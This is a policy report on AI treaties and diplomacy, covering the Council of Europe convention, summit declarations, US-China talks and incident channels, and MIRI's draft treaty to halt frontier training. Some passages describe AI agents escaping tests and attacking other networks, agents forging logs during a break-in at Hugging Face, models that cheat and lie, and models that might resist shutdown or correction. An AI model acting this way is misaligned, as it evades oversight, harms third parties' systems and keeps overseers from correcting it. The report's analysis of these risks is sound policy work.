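The third duty includes testing systems before first use "where appropriate". This is the convention's closest provision to a rule on frontier AI. A state could use it to require safety tests for every large model, or decide that tests are appropriate only for software that ranks welfare claims. The duty to consider a ban applies to uses of AI, and a party that considers a ban and rejects it has complied. No article limits training compute or research on recursive self-improvement.

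Under Article 3, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The article excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore apply to a test in which an agent escapes the test environment and breaks into other people's computers.

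Negotiators disagreed most about private companies. Several governments, including the United States, wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities, while the EU wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise, the convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must address the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main chapters or by taking "other appropriate measures".

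The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the three declarations that signatories had made by 23 October 2026. Norway will apply the main chapters to private companies. Ukraine chose other measures, which it did not specify. The EU will apply the chapters through the AI Act to companies that place AI systems on the European market, or make them available or use them there. The convention therefore adds little to the existing duties of a model developer in Europe. Neither the convention nor the AI Act would apply to a laboratory in Texas that never sells in Europe.

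If the United States ratified the convention, it could choose the second option and declare that voluntary testing agreements with developers were its appropriate measures. Other parties might object that this did not meet the convention's purpose, but they could not take the dispute to court without American consent, because the convention leaves disagreements to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose. The convention also requires each party to have its own oversight bodies and to report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss a poor report, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose a fine. A party can leave on about three months' notice, which would be far too short for a treaty meant to prevent breakout.

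The convention was not in force in December 2026, although some websites give November 2025 as the starting date. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three further months have passed, as the Council of Europe explains. In October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still lacked all three of the ratifications it needed from members. Even if four more countries, at least three of them members, had ratified on 24 October, the convention could not have entered into force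 before 1 February 2027.

Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members, among them the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China has not signed. Over two years after the convention opened for signature, no country had ratified it in its own name, even though it requires so little that a government could comply without restraining any frontier developer. Ratification may be a low priority for parliaments, in which case a treaty about a more urgent danger could be ratified faster. But a treaty that imposed substantial limits would also face serious opposition.

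### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Political leaders' strongest language about AI risk appears in summit declarations, which are not legally binding. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies on them, but accepted that each country might take a different approach and did not commit to any specific tests or limits.

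The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to setting rules, mostly through promises from companies. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that level. In a treaty, that promise would be a conditional halt. But each company set its own level and judged its own results, and a company that broke its promise faced only embarrassment. Governments said in a separate statement that they would work on common thresholds before the next summit. China took part in Seoul but did not sign that statement.

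The main declaration of the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no such thresholds. About 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, endorsed a text on inclusive and sustainable AI that gave little space to severe risks. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The UK's refusal was partly a protest against the text's weakness, as British officials complained that it was too vague on global governance and national security.

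More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit. It focuses on access to AI, skills and economic growth, and its initiatives are voluntary. The American delegation could sign it while rejecting global governance of AI at the same event. The declaration has about three times as many signatories as Bletchley's but covers catastrophic risk less. A host who wants many signatures has good reason to cut sentences that a reluctant government might refuse.

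Smaller groups of countries have not always done better. The G7's AI commitments at its 2026 summit in France centred on child safety, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, although the leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

The *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security*, which President Emmanuel Macron of France promoted, is the most detailed of the political texts and is separate from the 2025 Paris summit declaration. Leaders and company executives signed it on 9 November 2026. Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported a first list of six countries and ten companies, which remained open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain,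 Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. It does not include the United States, China, Google or Meta.

The text has no clause stating that it is not legally binding, so a lawyer would have to infer the signatories' intention. It appears to be a political declaration, because companies signed alongside presidents, it has no provisions on ratification or entry into force, and many of its sentences only "recognize" or "acknowledge" something.

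Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment goes further than the EU AI Act clearly does, but it does not specify when a company must use the mechanism or who should test that it works. An untested mechanism provides limited assurance, partly because an advanced model might interfere with its own shutdown.

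Other promises depend on rules that may not exist. The signatories undertake to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This promise has substance in the EU, where the AI Act applies, but not in countries without such standards. Developers will support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text does not specify who decides when that is. The governments and companies see value in sharing timely information about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

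*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration was too weak. The complaint is fair, since the text contains no deadlines, no common limit on risk and no consequence for a company that does nothing. The declaration could still be useful as a draft, because its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared repository. Governments negotiating a safety-standards treaty would need comparable test results, and they would save time if the repository already existed.

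### China's AI cooperation organisation

China, meanwhile, proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, though many accounts still describe it as a proposal. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and Guterres attended the ceremony (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

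China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental organisation. States normally create such organisations by treaty, so the agreement probably binds its members once it is in force. Such agreements usually deal with membership, voting and budgets. The organisation's published aims are broad and include wider access to AI technology and the promotion of safe and ethical AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Chinese official accounts mention no limit on training and no power to inspect laboratories.

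The organisation could later host negotiations or work on technical standards, and its members might trust it more than a body based in Europe or America. But its membership is a problem for a treaty on frontier AI because the United States has not joined. China has not signed the Council of Europe convention. The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, have both supported General Assembly resolutions and summit declarations, which impose no duties, but none of the binding texts has both countries' signatures.

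### Four questions for each text

| Text | Whom does it bind? | What must they do? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024) | Nobody | Nothing; it recommends safeguards for non-military AI | Nobody | Nothing |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Nobody in law | Keep political pledges, such as setting up the panel and the Dialogue | The General Assembly, in general reviews | Political criticism |
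| Resolution 79/325 (2025) | The UN bodies it created, but not states | Publish yearly scientific reports and hold a yearly meeting | The General Assembly | Nothing for states |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Its parties, once it enters into force | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law; address risks from private companies in a way each party chooses | National oversight bodies; a Conference of the Parties receives reports | Discussion and negotiation |
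| Summit declarations, Bletchley to New Delhi (2023–2026) | Nobody | Nothing in law; signatories state shared aims | Nobody | Political criticism |
| Company commitments from Seoul (2024) | Nobody in law | Set a risk limit and stop if a model would exceed it | Mostly the companies themselves | Damage to reputation |
| Paris Call (2026) | Nobody in law | Build shutdown mechanisms, share information and support some outside evaluation | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Damage to reputation |
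| Founding agreement of China's AI organisation (2026) | Probably its members, once it enters into force | Cooperate through the organisation; no known limits on AI development | No known inspectors | No known penalties |

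## What the United States and China have agreed in their AI talks

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at summits since 2023, during Joe Biden's presidency and then Donald Trump's. They have promised a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and American officials have announced two understandings about human control of weapons. None of this restricts how powerful either country's AI systems may become.

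### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They also restored military contacts, which China had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Press reports had predicted a ban on AI in the control of nuclear weapons, but the leaders announced none.

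The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from the agencies for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls on chips. Both delegations called the meeting constructive, but they issued separate accounts and produced no joint statement, project or rules. The governments later agreed to meet again, but no second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

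Biden and Xi met once more, in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House announced afterwards that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself.

The Lima statement would clearly rule out a system that launched missiles on its own. It is less clear whether it would rule out a system that detects an incoming attack, ranks the possible responses and gives a president six minutes to approve one. A human would still decide, but might have little practical choice except to follow the machine. The understanding probably required neither country to concede much, because the United States had already adopted a similar policy for its own forces in 2022 and no leader has an obvious interest in giving up the power to start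 a nuclear war. Limits on training frontier models would be much harder to agree on, because each government expects to gain from more capable systems.

### The Beijing summit and its aftermath

Chips dominated American and Chinese discussions of AI early in Trump's second term. Safety returned to the agenda in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how quickly capabilities were growing. During Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol for best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026) reported his remarks on 14 May in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

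China's account was broader. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced one by then, according to Geopolitechs. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but found them hard to combine with competition.

By July the two governments were planning talks for September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the American agenda, citing sources briefed on the planning. The United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. It planned to raise its complaints about distillation and its fear that a Chinese company would build a model as good at hacking as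 Mythos.

Chinese officials repeatedly told the Americans that the talks were important to them. They also doubted that the United States regulated its most advanced models adequately, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. A blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI apply equally to both countries' models. Equal limits would be a natural starting point for a treaty, but the blog's position does not bind the Chinese government.

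Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science adviser, also spoke with China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 innovation summit in the United States around the start of September. China signed the summit's Carolina Principles, which discourage governments from making rules specifically for AI. Chen calls this a rare case of China agreeing with the United States on technology, but a binding AI safety treaty would impose the kind of rules the principles discourage. At a G20 finance meeting that week, Bessent had what he called "limited" exchanges on AI with Chinese officials.

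### New York and Washington, September 2026

The September talks took place on Sunday the 20th at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent led the American delegation, which included the trade negotiator Jamieson Greer, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation. The officials discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations, although sources had told Chen to expect talks devoted exclusively to AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussions in one sentence, without details. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry later counted them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

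Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet late on the last evening. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises its AI provisions. Xinhua published the Chinese account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September, with AI as the seventh item.

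| | White House account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" or "SI" | "AI" throughout, with no mention of a new name |

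The American and Chinese accounts agree on substance. In both, the governments promise a dialogue and a channel, but no limits, tests or inspections. The dates differ slightly, and an October meeting would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

The difference in names could cause more trouble. In most writing on AI risk, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. If a treaty banned the development of superintelligence without defining it, the ban would cover all AI under the administration's usage, including spam filters. Conversely, a reader who took "SI incident" in the older sense might think it excluded accidents with existing models. Xi still spoke of AI in November, at least in Chinese accounts, so the Chinese government does not seem to have adopted the new term.

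The Chinese text also announces, outside its eight points, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. It does not connect the memorandum to AI, though officers would need such communication if an autonomous system caused a confrontation. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

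### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel lets one government quickly warn the other that an AI system has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm. Some commentators have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Its main use would be to prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and entered the network of a Chinese electricity supplier, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers, and their government might suspect preparations for war. The agent could make that mistake more likely by hiding its tracks. Chen recounts that the nearly 700 agents involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face tried to forge the logs. Washington could use the channel to explain that a commercial test had gone wrong, share the internet addresses and accounts the agent was using, and say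 when the company expected to shut it down. Beijing could then block the agent and hold off on retaliation.

The warning would help only if Beijing believed it. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could send the same explanation as cover. Chinese engineers would therefore need technical details to check against their own records. Even those would leave some doubt, since a real attacker might hand over the details of one operation to protect another.

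Bessent returned to the subject in a speech on 10 November. He said the two sides would share ways of testing advanced models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. Berkowitz had noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. The published accounts leave at least these points open:

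- whether a government must send an alert or merely may
- how serious an incident has to be, and whether an escape that harms nobody abroad counts
- how soon the alert must follow the discovery
- what technical information it must contain
- whether the channel covers military and intelligence systems
- whether the recipient may publish the information or use it against the company involved

The EU AI Act has a reporting gap for escapes that harm nobody, and the channel could have the same gap. The other government would want to know about these escapes, but an alert would reveal a weakness in a leading company and perhaps the abilities of an unreleased model. Governments would be tempted to stay silent unless they had a clear duty to report. They also depend on what companies tell them.

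The terms could be much more precise, as they were in a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to render it harmless. An equivalent rule for AI would require a government to report an escaped system and have its developer shut it down. "Escaped system" would be harder to define than a nuclear detonation, but negotiators could start with unauthorised access to computers in the other country.

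The staffing of a communication channel matters as much as the wording of the agreement that sets it up. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI agent that copies itself across networks could do a great deal of damage while officials in Beijing waited for permission to answer. A useful channel would therefore need people on duty at all hours with the authority to exchange technical data before their leaders had decided on a political response.

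### Shenzhen and the military understanding

In October, the two governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next Trump-Xi meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump also spoke against global AI rules at the summit.

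The most specific outcome became public a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the trip's major achievements and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

But Bessent described the understanding in several ways that would have different effects. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions". Taken literally, that would prohibit the automatic guns that warships already use against incoming missiles, because the guns can fire faster than a sailor could approve each shot. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that a human must be involved before a major operation is launched. Those versions would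 allow the guns. They might also allow a drone to choose its own targets once an officer had ordered the operation, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether to allow that.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the Lima statement used for nuclear weapons. An officer who presses a button every time the software recommends it would still count as involved in the decision. A written agreement could give the promise more substance by specifying what information and how much time the officer must have, and which decisions software may never make.

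The Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm Bessent's. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), posted on the State Council's website, reports Xi saying that the countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. This fits Bessent's version, but the account does not mention weapons or any agreement about them. The omission is only weak evidence that Bessent overstated the result, because the account also leaves out the dialogue and the incident channel, which China had already announced in September. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, which could include AI commitments.

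Neither account includes an agreed text on military AI. Bessent's changing descriptions suggest that the terms were too vague to meet the US test for a binding oral agreement, so the understanding looks like a political commitment. If officials produce a text, its wording will show which of his versions, if any, the Chinese government accepted.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, so Washington may regard the leaders' conversation as the next exchange. The Chinese account describes no separate session. On 23 November the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held an online discussion titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* about how the governments were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel (Brookings, 2026). Trump and Xi have another chance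 to discuss the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What each outcome requires

No published outcome of these meetings assigns anyone to check compliance or sets a consequence for a breach beyond political criticism. The outcomes differ in what the two governments are expected to do and, slightly, in how close each outcome comes to a legal duty.

| Outcome | Whom does it bind? | What must they do? |
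|---|---|---|
| Woodside (November 2023) | Nobody in law | Hold government talks on AI risks |
| Geneva (May 2024) | Nobody | Nothing; the delegations exchanged views |
| Lima (November 2024) | Nobody in law | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing (May 2026) | Nobody in law | Start a dialogue; in Bessent's account, also set up a protocol on non-state actors |
| New York (September 2026) | Nobody | Nothing specific that either side has published on AI |
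| Washington: dialogue (September 2026) | Nobody in law, as far as the published accounts show | Meet again and exchange views |
| Washington: incident channel (September 2026) | Nobody in law, as far as the published accounts show | Set up the channel; no published duty to send alerts |
| Washington: military memorandum (September 2026) | Depends on the final text | Conclude a text on crisis communication; no stated link to AI |
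| Shenzhen (November 2026) | Probably nobody in law | In Bessent's account, involve humans in military decisions |

Over three years the commitments have become more practical. They began with an agreement to talk and now include a channel that officials could use in an emergency. None of them limits development, so laboratories in both countries could train models of any size, and use those models to design new ones, without breaking any commitment in the table.

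### Security officials, diplomats and trade negotiators

Each government changed which agencies led the talks over time, and the choice affected what they discussed. In Geneva, China put diplomats responsible for North America in charge, ahead of the agencies that usually handle technical AI policy. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise the relationship, much as it had used earlier talks on climate change. The Americans sent national security and technology officials, who wanted to discuss specific dangers. These different aims may be one reason the meeting produced so little.

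In 2026 the economic officials took over the AI talks. Bessent and He already ran the trade negotiations, so they could add AI to an existing series of meetings. The New York round was the eighth in that series, whereas the Geneva talks had only one round. Both men also had close access to their leaders. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on the incident channel in New York, and Trump and Xi agreed to it within a week.

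The trade setting also encouraged modest aims. Bessent had said in May that he did not want to stifle innovation, and he praised the voluntary cooperation of American companies. Sharing best practices and asking laboratories to police themselves fit that approach, but mandatory limits on training would conflict with it and would require support from security officials. Neither the US Treasury nor China's Commerce Ministry tests frontier models or commands armed forces, so other agencies would have to run a serious testing regime and carry out the promise Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

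A trade dispute could also disrupt cooperation on AI safety. In September, the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months, leaving its future to be decided at the Miami summit. If the truce collapsed, either government might suspend the AI dialogue along with other contacts. China similarly broke off climate talks and military contacts in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The incident channel would be most valuable during such a crisis, which is a good reason to put it under officials who do not negotiate tariffs.

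China considered another arrangement in which, according to Chen, its delegation might have been led by Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Ding would have brought more authority over Chinese AI developers, but Bessent would not have been an obvious counterpart for him. The choice of lead agency only partly explains the results. By September 2026, both governments had seen AI agents break out of tests and attack other companies' computers, which the officials in Geneva had not seen.

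### Unofficial talks

Scientists, former officials and business people from the two countries also meet privately. Diplomats call these meetings Track II when no one takes part in an official role, and Track 1.5 when officials join the others. Participants can test a proposal without committing their governments to it.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI, acted as a go-between before the September talks. He sounded out Chinese contacts on American proposals, one of Chen's sources said. In late August, participants in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing discussed guardrails for AI, according to the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who took part. Neither effort produced a public agreement, but these private discussions may help explain why the two governments settled on the incident channel so quickly.

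Unofficial groups have also done technical work that a treaty would need. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and in 2024 they published a glossary so that participants would use terms the same way. The disagreement over "super intelligence" shows why shared definitions are useful.

Scientists in unofficial talks have gone much further than their governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, endorsed a set of "red lines" for AI development. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That would restrict some forms of recursive self-improvement, which is missing from every official outcome in the table. The scientists could agree on it partly because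 they did not have to decide who would inspect the laboratories or what either country would give up if the other cheated.

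## The case for a treaty that halts frontier AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty that would make the scientists' red line on self-improvement enforceable. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and it appeared again in conference proceedings in July 2026. The treaty would prohibit, possibly for decades, nearly all frontier training and the research that makes training more efficient. The draft uses "superintelligence" in its older sense, not the Trump administration's.

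### Why its supporters want a halt

The argument begins with how developers make models. An automated process, not an engineer, adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model is pursuing or how it will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point to models that cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. A company that notices such a fault in a chatbot can correct it, but a superintelligence could prevent the correction, so its builders would have to get it right the first time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI concluded in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction.

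One can support a halt without sharing that certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and many people in the field give figures of about that size. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. These figures are judgements that can't be checked against past cases. But the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

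Frontier AI development also raises a question of consent, since a few companies would be taking the risk on behalf of everyone else. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was both a scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in".

The strategic part of the argument is that it doesn't matter who builds the system. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with aims its builders did not intend, would kill its builders too. A government that believed this would want the race to stop even if it were winning. But one country stopping alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese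 company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore conclude that a halt has to cover every country capable of frontier development.

Proponents also want the halt to start early. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake well short of the edge. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that inspection would be harder if a dangerous model already existed, because inspectors would have to watch everyone with enough hardware to run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The largest open-weight models fit into about a terabyte, and no government could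 prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

AI companies hope that AI systems will work out how to make more advanced systems safe, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems capable enough may already be misaligned. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on the plan, but it does not show that the plan would fail. They accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but ask for a longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A halt of any length helps only if researchers make progress during it. They would have to work with models not much more capable than today's, from which they may learn little about superintelligence.

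### What the MIRI agreement prohibits and allows

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

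Article I forbids the parties from developing superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability. Article II therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector would only have to prove how large the training run was.

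| Training run | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Less than a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | Up to two years' work for the same chips |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴), GPT-4 (above 10²⁵) |
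| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | A major upgrade of an existing model |

The prohibition starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold, so it would stop some models that the EU does not presume to pose a systemic risk. The developer in the earlier examples, with 100,000 chips, would reach the limit in about seven hours, and its 90-day run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 300 times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Developers seldom publish the compute used for their newest models, but the leading models of December 2026 are almost certainly far above the limit.

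People could still use those models. The agreement permits inference, which means running an already trained model, so a company could keep selling access to its existing chatbot but could not train a much larger successor. It could adapt the old model, but on the example developer's cluster an adaptation run would reach the 10²³ limit in about 42 minutes. The EU AI Act counts several such runs on the same model together. The agreement's definitions leave this open, although inspectors could refuse the second run.

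For a training run that needs approval, the developer would have to submit all its code and an estimate of the compute, and let officials examine the training data under supervision. Inspectors on site would check that the run used only techniques on an approved list. Much would depend on whether that list included distillation from larger existing models. The technical body could pause the run if the model began showing worrying abilities. It could also approve exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

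To stop small laboratories from slowly exceeding these limits unseen, the agreement also covers chip clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of entry into force, owners would have to place these clusters in declared facilities open to inspection. They would keep ownership of the chips and could use them remotely. New chips would go from monitored factories to these facilities.

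The council could also cap annual chip production. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that this might be necessary because computing power keeps growing during a pause, so each year a secret project could overtake the frozen frontier in less time. If a government could hide 1 percent of its chips and its total number of chips doubled, the hidden project would need half as long.

The most unusual rules cover research into better AI chips, training spread across many sites, and methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. The technical body would divide this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call the restrictions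 regrettable but necessary to keep the compute limits effective.

Advocates of a halt cite American nuclear law as a precedent. Since 1946, some information about atomic weapons has been secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. But the courts never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. Research on machine learning is also far more widespread than weapons design ever was, and its boundaries are unclear. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how to verify compliance with a ban but does not settle what the ban should cover.

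Some other proposals to limit AI are much less restrictive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) found four proposals that would ban training above a set amount of compute. MIRI's limit is the lowest. Another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two, by Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre, set it at 10²⁷ and would regulate training from 10²⁵ upward. The example developer's run would be legal under these two if it met their conditions. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would therefore allow progress beyond many existing models, whereas MIRI's limit would force developers to train well below the current frontier.

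### The draft treaty published with the book

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same compute limits as the MIRI agreement and nearly the same fifteen articles. Its drafters admit that they are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law". The two texts differ mainly in who would be in charge.

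| | MIRI agreement | Draft published with the book |
|---|---|---|
| Main institution | A coalition with a technical body | A new International Superintelligence Agency |
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Voting | Every member must agree | Usually a majority |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval |
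| Restricted research | Significant advances in general-purpose AI, and work that undermines checking | Any improvement in frontier methods, and all AI paradigms beyond machine learning |
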